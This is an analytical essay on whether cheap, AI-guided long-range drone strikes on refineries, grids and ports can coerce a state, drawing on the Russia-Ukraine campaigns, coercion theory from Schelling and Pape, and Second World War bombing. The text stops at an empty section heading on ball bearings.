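# Can cheap AI-guided long-range drones coerce a state by striking its economy?

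## What it means to coerce a state by striking its economy

Strategic bombing is air attack on a country's economy, government or population rather than on its forces at the front. Germany tried it in the First World War by raiding British cities with airships and bombers, and advocates have promised ever since that enough damage at home will make a government give way before anyone has to defeat its army. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, distinguishes it from tactical airpower, which helps troops win a battle, and from operational airpower, which cuts bridges and railways to slow enemy units. Strategic airpower is meant to change the enemy's policy, or win the war, by itself.

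An economic strike is an attack on production, energy, transport or trade that aims to weaken a state or change its policy. Russia and Ukraine now send thousands of cheap drones a month at each other's refineries, power grids and ports.

### The two campaigns

Russia's campaign began in autumn 2022. *The Geography of Coercion* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) counts about 510 missiles and drones that October. Roughly half were Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that Russia had first launched the month before. By the second half of 2025, Russia was launching 5,000 to 6,000 Shahed-type drones a month and using ballistic and cruise missiles against more valuable targets. It targets power stations, substations, gas storage, railways and ports, and attacks the grid most heavily in winter. In 2025 Russian planners also seem to have singled out the grid east of the Dnipro River,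 apparently hoping that overloads there would spread through the whole network. Russia demands that Ukraine withdraw from the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, give up joining NATO and accept neutrality.

Ukraine had few long-range missiles and relied on drones. CEPA's *Ukraine's Drones Say Just Stop Oil* traces its attacks on Russian refineries and oil depots back to September 2023. In 2024 they grew into a sustained campaign. Chatham House's *Ukraine's best defence against Putin's energy war is more attacks on Russia's* (2025) reports that by autumn 2025 the drones had reached Tyumen in Siberia, and Ukraine had also hit oil export sites on the Baltic and the branch of the Druzhba pipeline that supplies Hungary and Slovakia. Late that year Ukraine began attacking tankers of the "shadow fleet", the ships that carry Russian crude despite sanctions. In late June 2026 President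 Volodymyr Zelensky announced a 40-day "influence operation" against Russia, and Meduza's *Zelensky announces new Ukrainian long-range operations in response to Russian strikes* (2026) reported that he approved further long-range attacks in September. In October Russia was widening its strikes on Kyiv's energy and transport, and Zelensky was promising heavier strikes on refineries, according to Murdoch's *As Russia expands attacks on Kyiv, Ukraine prepares to hit Moscow's oil* (2026).

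Both campaigns use one-way attack drones, unmanned aircraft that fly to their targets and explode there, such as Russia's Shahed-136 and Ukraine's FP-1. Some now carry AI guidance, onboard software that finds the way without satellite signals or recognises the target on approach, but people still choose the target. Low price, long range and autonomy are separate properties, though writers often treat them as one. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Russia and Ukraine's Strategic Droning Campaigns* describes weapons that have one without the others. The faster Shahed-238 has the range, but an export catalogue listed it at $1.4 million apiece and Russia soon stopped using it. The Lancet, which Russia uses against vehicles, gained software that locks on to a target but still can't reach a distant factory. Ukraine converted an ultralight aeroplane to attack a drone plant some 600 miles away. Price determines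 how many drones an attacker can send, range determines which plants it can threaten, and guidance helps a drone find its target when the defender jams its signals.

### Coercion, brute force and wearing an enemy down

Coercion means using force or threats to make an opponent choose to change its policy. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling described the difference between brute force and coercion as one between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". He called forcing a change of course "compellence", and he also counted deterrence, which keeps an opponent from acting in the first place, as coercion. Compellence is the relevant form for strikes in the middle of a war.

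In 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) describes how President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make them stop. This is a clear case of coercion because all three could have kept fighting but decided to stop. By contrast, Mueller's *The Essence of Coercive Air Power* gives Israel's 1981 air attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as an example of pure destruction. The attack set back Iraq's nuclear programme whether or not Baghdad still wanted a bomb.

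Wearing an enemy down is slower, but it also needs no decision from the enemy. At Verdun in 1916 the Germans saw themselves as grinding up the French army, and an army that has lost enough men is no longer an obstacle. Schelling chose Verdun as an example because the same shelling and deaths would also be coercion if the Germans meant to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that surrender would come as a relief.

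Zelensky's own statements mix the two aims. After strikes on two refineries in June 2026, he wrote that each attack meant "fewer resources serving Russia's war machine, and another step toward peace" (Xinhua, *Ukraine strikes 2 oil refineries in Russia*, 2026). The first phrase describes wearing Russia down, and the second may describe coercion. In another statement, he said that Russia had to decide that the time for war was over (Radio Svoboda, *Операція України проти російської нафтопереробки триває*), which is plainly a coercive aim. In October 2025, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London had described only the aim of wearing Russia down, saying that Ukraine hoped to hurt the Russian economy enough to slow the war (RUSI, *How Ukraine refinery strikes and US sanctions are squeezing Russia at home*, 2025). Mixing the two aims is not unusual. Schelling noticed that the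 governments behind the blockades of both world wars never quite settled whether they wanted to make the war unendurable for civilians or to starve the enemy's forces of supplies. They didn't have to choose as long as either result was welcome.

Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, the standard study of coercion from the air, counts coercion as a failure if the attacker gives up before the target concedes, if the attacks continue and the target does not comply, or if the attacker gets its way only by defeating the target completely. An attacker can therefore win the war and still fail to coerce. Mueller adds that a concession counts only if the target would not have made it anyway, and that partial concessions are common enough to make a simple tally of wins and losses misleading. By these tests, a refinery campaign that left Russia's army short of diesel and helped Ukraine hold its line would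 be a military success, but it would count as successful coercion only if Moscow changed its policy because of it.

Economic strikes are hard to analyze without distinguishing coercion from war, because drones cannot occupy territory. Unless they cripple the enemy's ability to fight, any political result they achieve depends on a decision in Moscow or Kyiv. However, Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, challenges the premise that coercion differs fundamentally from war, and Pape himself admits that threatening an army with defeat and actually defeating it can look alike while the fighting lasts.

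### Punishment and denial

A coercer can work on that decision in two main ways. Punishment raises the cost of resisting, usually by hurting the population or the economy. Denial convinces the opponent that its military plan will fail. Pape expresses the target's choice in a formula:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

Here R is the value of resisting, B is what the state stands to gain or keep by fighting on, and p(B) is its estimate of the chance of getting it. C is the harm the state would suffer by fighting on, and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. When R falls below zero, the state should concede.

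Invented numbers show how the two methods differ. Suppose a government values a disputed province at 100 and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of holding it. It puts the harm from continuing the war at 50, with an 80 per cent chance of suffering it. Then R is 60 minus 40, or 20, and it fights. Punishment that raises the harm from 50 to 70 lowers R to 4, and it still fights. Denial that leaves the harm unchanged but cuts the chance of success from 60 to 35 per cent lowers R to minus 5, so it concedes. Different numbers could make punishment more effective. Pape concluded from his cases that coercion in conventional wars works mainly through denial, but that does not follow from the formula alone.

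The size of the demand matters because a state that places enormous value on what it would give up can suffer enormous losses and still be better off resisting. Mueller thinks the stakes decide more cases than any other factor, and complains that observers keep treating it as a surprise when weak pressure fails to win huge concessions.

An economic strike can work by punishment, denial or both. A burning refinery may leave drivers queuing for petrol, which is punishment, and the army's tanks short of fuel, which is denial. Strikes on power stations and railways can also have both effects, so it is seldom possible to tell from a list of targets how an attacker expects to win. CSIS finds that Russia uses both methods, attacking supply routes behind the front to weaken Ukraine's army and attacking the grid and cities to make holding out more painful.

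Great damage can change a state's calculation too little to make it concede, or not at all. Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War sank a great deal of shipping and reduced Britain's imports of raw materials, but Britain went on fighting for northern France and Belgium, and the campaign helped bring the United States into the war against Germany. Pape distinguishes combat effectiveness, which is how efficiently a force destroys its targets, from strategic effectiveness, which is whether the destruction achieves the political goal. Better weapons improve the first almost automatically but do not guarantee the second. Coercion is hard even for strong states. Biddle cites a review of five studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, which found that attempts to compel succeed only about 35 per cent of the time.

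### Five links

Pape describes the logic of a bombing campaign as a sequence from force to targets to a mechanism to political change. Mueller's advice to planners, to decide why to hit something before deciding what to hit, follows from this sequence. For strikes on an economy, the sequence has five links.

1. The weapons arrive. Defenders shoot drones down, jam them or lead them astray with false signals. The arrival rate, the share of launched drones that reach their targets, is hard to know from outside. Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down 328 Ukrainian drones after the evening of 24 July 2026 and did not say how many it had missed (Radio Svoboda's *Зеленський* (2026)). A drone that fails to arrive may still use up an expensive interceptor, but it stops no refinery.

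2. Output falls. A Shahed typically carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, as little as a tenth of a standard Russian missile's load, so much depends on hitting something fragile or flammable. Plants also reopen. A running total of every refinery that drones have ever hit therefore overstates the loss, and the better measure is capacity offline, the refining capacity that is not working at a given time.

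3. The state cannot adapt. Pape argues that modern economies have no breaking point below which they suddenly collapse. They decline by steps, while managers ration, repair and find substitutes. Britain depended more and more on imported food between the Napoleonic wars and the Second World War, and blockades still failed to starve it out, partly because its ability to cope with shortages grew faster than its dependence.

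4. The loss matters to the people who decide. Leaders who care enough about a war will often pass the pain on to their populations. Schelling's example is London in 1940. Churchill feared that Londoners might panic, but to his government the bombs were chiefly a source of inefficiency, since they disrupted transport and made people late for work. What was terror in the street was an administrative problem in the cabinet.

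5. Those people expect relief if they concede. Biddle states the rule bluntly: a target that will suffer either way has no reason to give in. It has to know what the attacker wants and believe that the attacks will stop once it complies. It also has to find the terms less costly than more war. Ukraine, for instance, would have to believe that Russia would not come back for more after Ukraine had surrendered land and accepted neutrality.

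Coercion requires all five links to hold, whereas a campaign that aims only to wear the enemy down needs just the first three, provided the shortage reaches the army. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet, writing in the 1920s, built a theory that also depended on a chain of assumptions. As Devereaux reconstructs it, bombers had to escape interception, find their cities and carry enough explosive, and the bombing then had to break civilian morale. Devereaux writes that none of those assumptions held. Later sections test the five links against earlier wars and this one.

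### "Long-range sanctions"

Kyiv calls its campaign "long-range sanctions". An opinion article in the Kyiv Post explains this as drones doing what trade sanctions failed to do. The comparison is fair up to a point. Like strikes, sanctions can be used either to deprive an enemy of resources or to change its mind, and a government under sanctions can also find substitutes, shift the hardship onto others or doubt that relief will come. One of Mueller's examples of excessive expectations is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after its 1979 invasion of Afghanistan.

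Sanctions depend on third parties refusing to do business with the target. Banks have to turn down payments and insurers have to turn down ships, and the sanctions leak wherever someone is willing to deal. RUSI's *Ukraine's 'Kinetic Sanctions' Change the Game* links Ukraine's attacks on tankers to Kyiv's frustration with this kind of leakage. Drone strikes don't need third parties to cooperate, but the drones do have to get past air defences.

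Sanctions leave refineries intact, so trade can resume if governments lift them. Ukraine can offer to spare Russia further damage by stopping its strikes, but Russia would still have to repair the damage already done. That weakens the offer, because in Schelling's account the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, just as a hostage is valuable only alive. Pape answers that conventional weapons destroy too slowly to use up everything of value, so the attacker always has more to threaten. Ukraine can also threaten a refinery again once Russia has repaired it.

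In practice, strikes and sanctions work together. CEPA's *Ukraine Strikes Russia's Central Nervous System* urges Western governments to aim sanctions at the supply of parts for damaged refineries, which would make it harder for Russia to adapt. Sanctions are also relevant to Russia's own strikes. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* describes a Russian military intelligence unit that evades sanctions to buy foreign electronics.

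But different governments control the drone strikes and the sanctions, and their aims are not quite the same. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe warned in *Ukraine's Kinetic Sanctions Against Russian Energy Infrastructure Add New Pressure to Global* of a possible split between Ukraine and its Western backers, who aim to limit Russia's income from fuel. Strikes that take fuel off the market can raise its price for everyone, including those backers. The split would matter most if Moscow considered a concession, because Kyiv can promise to stop the drones but only Western governments can lift their sanctions.

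## Three answers to the question

Analysts who agree that drones are wrecking Russian refineries disagree about how the damage will affect Russian policy. Some think cheap, accurate drones have removed the reasons bombing an economy used to fail as coercion. Others think it failed for political reasons that better weapons don't change. A third group expects the strikes to weaken Russia and give Ukraine bargaining power, but not to make Russia surrender. Most of this writing concerns Ukraine's campaign, but the arguments should also apply to Russia's strikes on Ukraine, so anyone who expects economic pain to change the Russian government's mind has to explain why it has not yet changed Ukraine's.

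### The drones change the result

People who hold this view blame bombing's poor record on the tools. A raid in the Second World War could require hundreds of aircraft and their crews, many of the bombs missed, and managers often had time to make repairs before the bombers returned. Jefferson Burges and John Nagl of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, also contrast the accuracy of 1940s bombers with that of Ukraine's drones. Drones are also cheap enough to be expendable. Vilni Media's *Kyiv to Moscow* (2025) puts the price of an FP-1 at about $55,000 and output at more than a hundred a day, so a year's production would cost roughly $2 billion. The heavier Lyutyi has a range of 2,000 kilometres and uses machine vision to guide itself to the target.

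Accuracy matters because the rest of a refinery depends on a few units. Crude oil first goes through a distillation unit, which heats it and separates it into the streams that become petrol, diesel and fuel oil. Sergiy Makogon, an energy executive who writes for CEPA, reports that on 6 July 2026 drones flew some 2,700 kilometres to Omsk, Russia's largest refinery, and damaged two distillation units that together handle about 75 per cent of its production. The refinery stopped work, and Reuters expected repairs to take months. Vivdych (2026), in *We don't need to hit the entire plant*, reports that The Washington Post examined 54 strikes and that more than half appear to have damaged units of this kind.

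Such damage is hard to repair. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who once ran Russia's largest oil company, argues in *What Moscow doesn't know about its own oil refineries* that a plant that has burned and been soaked by firefighters needs a full shutdown and new units, not routine maintenance. Voloshin (2026), in *Running on empty*, adds that Russian refineries depend on foreign components that sanctions restrict, and found in August that repairs were falling behind new damage.

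Michael Bohnert, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, builds his case on this race. According to a paraphrase of his work in MiGFlug's *The WW2 Lesson Russia Is About to Learn* (2026), Ukraine struck refineries every two or three days in 2025 and almost daily in 2026, while the typical repair lengthened from about two weeks to about four. Multiplying the number of strikes per day by the length of a repair gives the number of repairs under way at any time:

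repairs under way = strikes per day × days per repair

One strike every two and a half days, with 14 days per repair, produces a backlog of about six repairs. One strike a day, with 28 days per repair, produces a backlog of 28. That is about a fivefold increase, even if Ukraine hits nothing more important than before. The estimate is rough, because some strikes damage nothing that matters and others hit a plant that is already shut, but it shows why people in this camp care so much about frequency. Two years earlier, the energy analyst Sergey Vakulenko wrote in *How Serious Are Ukrainian Drone Attacks for Russia?* (2024) that Ukraine could damage refineries faster than Russia fixed them if it kept up that March's pace and Russian air defences did not improve.

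In late August 2025 the historian Phillips O'Brien of the University of St Andrews published two essays proposing a strategic air campaign for Ukraine designed around these facts. The second aimed to crush Russian mobility through attacks on oil and railways. An army needs both fuel and a way to move it. In a follow-up, *A Strategic Air Campaign For Ukraine*, O'Brien (2025) addressed readers' natural doubt about whether Ukraine could manage anything on the scale of the American and British bombing of Germany from 1943 to 1945. The proposal fits his reading of that war. Burges and Nagl summarise his book *How the War Was Won* as arguing that Allied air and sea campaigns destroyed more Axis combat power than any battle did.

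By July 2026, in an article that Asia Times republished, O'Brien thought the campaign was working and that Russia had no answer in sight. He argues that long-range strike and air defence adapt more slowly than small drones at the front, where, as commentators often say, each side counters the other's weapons within weeks. Ukraine took almost three years to build its campaign, and after years of war it still relies on American Patriot missiles for its most advanced interceptions. If Russia adapts just as slowly, its losses will compound before it finds a counter.

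Burning refineries could change Russian policy in two ways. The first is by weakening the army. In an op-ed quoted in National Security Journal's *Is Russia's War Machine in Ukraine About to Run Out of Gas?*, Bohnert wrote that without reliable resupply the Russian military "will become less mobile and create opportunities for incremental Ukrainian victories". This is coercion by denial, and it doesn't require panic in Moscow. The second is by straining the Kremlin's finances. Makogon thinks the strikes shorten the war by raising its cost until Moscow sees that continuing "may become more expensive than ending it". O'Brien supports the financial argument with a report from the Kiel Institute, a German economics institute, which found that Russia had spent its reserves and that its budget deficit for the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the target for the whole year.

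Ukrainian officials want both results and a third. The Wall Street Journal's *The Russia-Ukraine Air War Has Entered a New, Deadlier Phase* (2026) lists Kyiv's declared aims as hitting military supply chains, cutting export revenue and causing enough disruption to make the war visible to ordinary Russians. Zelensky has called the strikes on oil "the most effective sanctions". Some outside supporters claim more than Kyiv. DiCianna, in *Don't Condemn Ukraine's Refinery Attacks*, calls the refinery attacks "the sort of campaign that can win a war", but Makogon says Ukraine has found no sure way to bring peace. To explain why Russia should give in when Ukraine has not, Jayanti (2025) argues in *Ukraine's War on Russian Oil Is Working* that Russia is a petrostate and has more to lose from a war on energy.

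The weakest step in this argument is the one from lost refining to lost revenue. O'Brien writes that between 33 and 43 per cent of Russian oil production was offline in early July, but those figures fit refining or petrol, not crude. RANE's *Ukrainian Strikes Deepen Russia's Fuel Refining Crisis* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expected Russia to produce 8.9 million barrels a day in 2026, against 9.2 million in 2025, a fall of about 3 per cent. Russia can export the crude it can't refine. It earns less that way, as Makogon notes, but a smaller margin on each barrel is a much smaller loss than a compounding collapse in income. To cause such a collapse, Ukraine would have to stop the crude from leaving port.

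### Bombing fails for political reasons

In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of the theory, Robert Pape starts by assuming that a target state already in a severe dispute cares more about winning it than about prestige or its leaders' personal power, because winning is the way to get both.

Punishment doesn't change a state's prospect of winning, and *Bombing to Win* explains why it seldom does enough harm to make the state concede. Conventional bombs do limited damage, governments can evacuate people and ration supplies, and people under attack tend to get angrier at the attacker than at their own leaders. That anger can make a state less willing to concede, because its leader would be giving in to an enemy the public now hates more. Pape studied 40 air campaigns from the First World War to 1991 and concluded that punishment is "rarely, if ever, effective". He allows one possible exception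 since then, NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, but thinks the threat of a ground invasion explains that case better.

Denial attacks the opponent's prospect of winning, and Pape illustrates the difference with Vietnam. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to coerce Hanoi, while bombing in 1972 got it to negotiate, although the later raids killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. By then, North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop. Washington was also asking for less by 1972, so the comparison is imperfect. Pape reckons that a coercer who succeeds through denial has usually spent almost as much time and money as outright victory would have taken.

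In practice, denial usually means what Pape calls hammer and anvil. Troops must mass to hold off a ground attack, which exposes them to aircraft, but if they scatter to avoid the aircraft, they lose to the ground attack. Precision weapons have made the air attacks far more effective, because aircraft can now reliably hit tanks, bridges and command posts that thousands of unguided bombs used to miss. Pape sees no such gain against economies. Air forces could always destroy a power station or a factory if they dropped enough bombs. Using one bomb instead saves effort but doesn't change the choice the government faces.

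Accurate bombing encourages a mistake that Pape calls the smart-bomb trap, a term he applied to Israel's air war against Iran in 2025. Leaders who watch every bomb hit its target come to expect political results that bombing can't deliver. When the enemy does not yield, they are tempted to add targets, which may make the enemy more determined. An article in the Kyiv Independent contains a version of the leaders' reasoning. Its writer judged that Ukraine's strikes on fuel, munitions and air bases were too infrequent to deny Russia victory, observed that Moscow seemed intent on fighting on whatever its losses, and proposed switching to punishment. But punishment should be least effective against a government that will fight on whatever its losses.

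Pape's claim about unguided bombs needs qualifying, because only air forces with thousands of bombers could use them to destroy factories. Cheap drones now give Ukraine that ability, even though it lacks command of the air. If Pape is right, Ukraine will get the same results from striking factories as the great powers did.

There is some evidence for this from inside Russia. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's drone sanctions are working but don't expect a Russian revolt* said in 2025 that the strikes had cut export revenue and caused petrol shortages, but expected no meaningful opposition to the war to follow. By August 2026, the Soufan Center (2026) had found that support for the war fell as the fuel crisis deepened, which counts against the idea that bombing simply rallies people. But support for Putin did not clearly fall, and the centre thought a political crisis quite unlikely. RANE expected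 the disruption to leave Moscow with less money but not to make it scale down the war in the short term.

Burges and Nagl find Ukraine's campaign logical and think it is already hurting Russia's economy, but their conclusion is close to Pape's. They write that Ukraine will most likely also need to pose a real threat on the ground to compel Russia to stop.

In a 2022 critique of Pape, Simon Mace, an American air force intelligence officer, points out that Germany surrendered only after the Red Army had taken Berlin. By Pape's own definition that is a failure of coercion, so denial failed there too. Mace also thinks that punishment, not denial, brought Japan to surrender, and that a theory built on conventional wars is little help in understanding how to coerce a nuclear-armed state. The point about Germany is a good one, but it mostly shows that coercion of any kind is hard, and it doesn't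 strengthen the case for punishment. The nuclear point matters more for Ukraine, because a Russia that fears defeat on the ground has nuclear options that North Vietnam lacked.

Pape and Bohnert disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A refinery campaign that immobilised Russia's army would work by denial, which Pape thinks can succeed. But he doubts that bombing the economy is a good way to achieve denial, because a state at war can supply its army first and let everyone else go short. Their disagreement is therefore about whether the army or the rest of the country would run short of diesel.

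### Cheap drones and resolve

Strikes might also coerce by convincing the opponent that the attacker will not give up. Two American political scientists disagree about this mechanism. CSIS treats it as a purpose separate from punishment and denial, and describes it as demonstrating reach, resolve and the ability to keep imposing pain.

Abigail Post, in *Flying to Fail* (2019), argues that air power is a poor tool for coercion. She draws on the theory of costly signals, which holds that an action shows resolve only if a bluffer would hesitate to take it. Sending an army to a border is expensive, puts soldiers at risk and embarrasses a leader who then backs down. Aircraft can strike and return while risking few of the attacker's lives, so the opponent learns little about whether the attacker would accept a serious war. A pilotless drone that costs as much as a car should be an even weaker signal.

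Amy Zegart draws the opposite conclusion in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). She argues that in a long conflict, what matters to the target is whether the attacker can keep going, and an attacker that pays little for each strike can keep going for a long time. An expensive threat may be less believable because the target can see that the attacker will eventually stop. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they gave costly signals less weight than the theory assumes.

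Zegart's argument seems more useful in this war than Post's, which mainly concerns crises in which nobody yet knows who will fight. After more than four years and enormous casualties, Moscow already knows that Ukrainians will. It may well doubt how long Ukraine can keep hitting refineries, and a production line that turns out a hundred FP-1s a day is reasonable evidence that the strikes can continue. But Zegart had in mind armed drones that release a weapon and return, so the argument applies to drones that explode on arrival only while factories replace the ones Ukraine uses. Russia's Shahed production sends Kyiv the same signal. Either government could expect the strikes to continue and still find the pain bearable.

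### Attrition and bargaining power

Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst, thinks "Is it decisive?" is the wrong question to ask about strategic air power, because it almost never is. In *Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Campaign Against Russian Oil Infrastructure* (Missile Matters, spring 2026), he calls the effects of Ukraine's campaign "latent rather than decisive". They appear in Russia's budget and planning. Moscow has less money for the war when it rebuilds refineries or moves factories east, and the relocated factories have longer supply lines.

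Hoffmann concedes to the sceptics that, when he wrote, Russia still had spare refining capacity and had not run out of fuel. But he thinks they use the wrong baseline. German arms output rose until the middle of 1944, yet it stayed well below what Germany would have produced without the bombing, and he wants analysts to judge Russia's losses by the same comparison. This is the right standard, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe how Russia would have done without the strikes. Other events also complicate the comparison. O'Brien estimates that the American war with Iran had brought Russia an extra $15 billion by May 2026, so Russian income could rise despite losses from the strikes.

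Missile Matters also explains why the campaign grew more effective in 2026. Ukraine had spent months destroying air defences as well as refineries. The research group Tochnyi counted confirmed engagements against 237 air defence targets and 196 radar and electronic warfare systems between June 2025 and March 2026. Russia is so large that its defences barely overlap in many places, so losing one battery can open a whole area to drones. Russia can move a factory beyond the Urals, but it can't move the export terminals at Primorsk, Ust-Luga and Novorossiysk. In the last full week of March, after strikes on the Baltic terminals and other disruptions, Russian oil exports fell by 43 per cent.

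A reader of Hoffmann's post asked what air power is for if it does not produce a decisive political result. Part of the answer is attrition, since a poorer Russia fights less well whatever its leaders decide. The other part is what Hoffmann calls "coercive leverage", though he does not spell out what Ukraine would use it to get. The simplest trade would be an energy truce, in which both sides stop hitting each other's energy sites. In a larger trade, Ukraine would end its strikes in return for a ceasefire. Russia could accept either deal without surrendering, but it would have to value relief from the strikes more than whatever it gave up.

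Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS describe a race between two such campaigns, with each side waiting for the other to reach its limit first. Ukraine is trying to drain the Russian state's income and turn powerful insiders against the war, while Russia is trying to exhaust Ukraine's air defences and its people until Kyiv has to negotiate on Russian terms. *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine*, a US Army War College publication, describes the Russian side in similar terms. In its account, the decisive question is whether Moscow can turn "a costly but sustainable war of attrition" into a settlement that weakens Ukrainian sovereignty.

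Jensen and Atalan expect more from the strikes than Hoffmann does. Writing after the NATO summit of July 2026, they called the two campaigns the efforts "most likely to force a settlement over the next six months". That period ends around January 2027, and Ukraine was still mounting major attacks in mid-November. Their figures also suggest that cheap drones contribute less to Russia's pressure than one would expect from the number launched. Ukraine often stops more than 85 per cent of Shaheds, but it was intercepting only 10.2 per cent of ballistic missiles in 2026. If Russia increased its launches towards winter, as it had in the past, it might fire 840 ballistic missiles that year, of which about 754 would get through.

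Ukraine has run into a similar limit. A small warhead is enough to set a distillation unit on fire, but bringing down a bridge takes something bigger. *Ukraine's Conventional Long-Range Strike Forces at the end of 2026* (Hoffmann, 2026) describes the attack of 17 November that brought down the road section of the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. Ukraine used eleven weapon systems, from propeller-driven drones to heavy cruise missiles. A few weeks later, a senior Ukrainian officer complained that the output of heavy missiles was still too low.

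Several specialists on Russia hold views close to Hoffmann's. Partsvania, in *How Ukraine's Campaign Against Refineries Is Reshaping Russia's War Economy*, finds that the attacks have neither collapsed the oil sector nor cut off export revenue, but have pushed Russia into selling crude it would rather refine. Mark Galeotti, in an interview-based article by Thal for Deutsche Welle, sees no reason to expect an economic collapse, a popular uprising or a coup, but doubts that Russia can keep up the war at its present intensity for much more than another year. Lesia Bidochko and Andreas Umland, two analysts at a Kyiv policy institute, agree that economic pain alone will not break an authoritarian government. They judge the strikes by whether they reduce Russia's ability to sustain its forces faster than Moscow adapts.

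This third answer is probably the easiest to defend, partly because it is the hardest to refute. Almost any damage wears an enemy down a little, and leverage can't be observed until someone uses it. The answer is useful only if it predicts something, such as a fall in Russia's military effort or a deal in which Russia gets relief from the strikes in exchange for concessions.

### What evidence would settle it

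The disagreement turns on seven questions.

1. Did earlier bombing fail because it did too little damage? If governments gave way once bombers had destroyed an essential industry, the old record says little about drones. If they fought on in the ruins, or conceded only when their armies were losing, Pape is right about the cause.

2. Can Ukraine damage refineries faster than Russia repairs them for a year or more? The test is capacity offline month by month, including the months in which Ukraine strikes less. Voloshin (2026), in *Hitting diesel*, reports that Russia built up fuel stocks during a pause in the strikes and claimed enough surplus to resume diesel exports, before a new wave in the autumn threatened a winter shortage.

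3. Do the defences catch up? O'Brien's forecast fails if the arrival rate drops sharply while Ukraine launches as many drones as before. It also fails, more slowly, if each drone that arrives costs Ukraine several times what it used to.

4. Does the shortage reach the army? Evidence would include cancelled sorties, idle trucks and attacks that commanders postponed for lack of fuel. If drivers, farmers and exporters absorb the whole loss, the strikes amount to punishment, whatever their planners intended.

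5. Has either government given up a demand because of the strikes? Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from four regions is the obvious one to watch. A Russian retreat from it while the front was stable would be strong evidence for Makogon. The same retreat after defeats on the ground would fit Pape better.

6. Will either side pay for a halt? Hoffmann's leverage is real if Moscow or Kyiv offers something of value for relief and keeps to the bargain. It is much weaker if both sides accept pauses only when they need time to rebuild.

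7. Do the strikes make the enemy fight harder or draw in other countries? Polls taken before and after shortages can show whether support for the war rises or falls. Retaliation is harder to read, because Russia was bombing Ukrainian power stations long before Ukrainian drones could reach Omsk.

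## Did bombing fail in the Second World War, and why?

Bombing in the Second World War did not coerce Germany, which fought on until Allied armies had overrun most of the country, but it did help to win the war, mainly by wrecking Germany's air force, fuel supply and railways. People who say that bombing failed may mean that it didn't help to win, that it didn't break civilian morale, or that it didn't stop German production before 1944. Bombing did lower German morale, but unhappy people kept working and had no way to make their government stop fighting. German arms output kept rising until the summer of 1944, though probably by less than it would have without the bombing.

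Much of the evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team of civilians and soldiers that the American Secretary of War set up in November 1944. Its investigators followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants and cities, collected company and government records, and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders, many of whom had reputations to protect. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the historian Adam Tooze argues that the interrogators believed far too much of what armaments ministry officials told them.

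### Bombers that missed

The Royal Air Force tried attacking German factories by day in 1940, lost too many aircraft and switched to bombing at night. In 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a British civil servant, compared crews' reports with photographs their aircraft had taken that June and July. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* quotes his finding that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The figure was one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and one in fifteen under a new moon. Even the aircraft that came within five miles could have bombed the wrong town, because a circle with that radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

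The British responded by choosing targets they could find. From February 1942 they bombed whole industrial cities, partly to destroy factory workers' homes. The Americans preferred to aim at particular plants in daylight, but cloud, smoke and German guns made their bombing inaccurate too. The Survey calculated that only about 20 per cent of the bombs the Americans aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The figure peaked at 70 per cent in February 1945.

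For years the Allies also dropped very few bombs. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, put the average at 7,000 tons a quarter until early 1943. The quarterly total then rose above 50,000 tons, and it averaged 225,000 from the spring of 1944. World Commerce Review's *Economic warfare* estimates that three-quarters of the Allied bombs aimed at Germany's economy fell in the last year of the war. The early campaign is therefore a poor test of what heavy and accurate bombing can do to an economy.

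### Rising arms output

Tooze cites an index of German arms output that rose from 100 in February 1942, when Albert Speer became armaments minister, to 230 in February 1944 and 330 that July. The last part of the rise is especially hard to reconcile with effective bombing, because it came just after American aircraft had attacked every known aircraft factory in Germany. The Survey found that the German air force accepted more aircraft in March 1944, the month after the heaviest attacks, than in January.

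Germany could absorb the early damage because many factories worked only one shift, machinery stood idle and civilians were still consuming a good deal. Most industrial plants were on the edges of cities, where raids on the centre often missed them. In ten cities that the Survey studied closely, production largely recovered within a few weeks of a raid. From the spring of 1944, aircraft factories worked a 72-hour week, and their managers drew on forced labourers and concentration camp prisoners, many of whom died.

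The index overstates what Speer's ministry achieved. Tooze points out that even a simple fighter took six months to build, so the special staff that Speer's ministry and the air ministry set up in February 1944 can't have caused much of the increase by July. The air ministry had already gathered some 560,000 extra workers. Speer also inflated the July total he presented to Nazi officials by adding the output expected in the first week of August.

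Output made no sustained progress from July 1943 to February 1944, and Tooze blames the British attacks on the Ruhr in the spring and summer of 1943. According to HistoryNet's summary of his case, the raids left Germany 400,000 tons of steel short each month, and the shortage of steel parts spread to factories that had not been bombed. The Survey's estimate of the damage was much smaller. It put the fall in Ruhr steel production at about 10 per cent and noted that air raid alerts, which sent workers to the shelters, reduced production more than the bombs did. Both could be right if a modest loss of steel held up a large number of finished weapons. The British moved on to Hamburg in July 1943 and to Berlin that autumn, so nobody knows what another six months of raids on the Ruhr would have done.

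### Ball bearings and substitution

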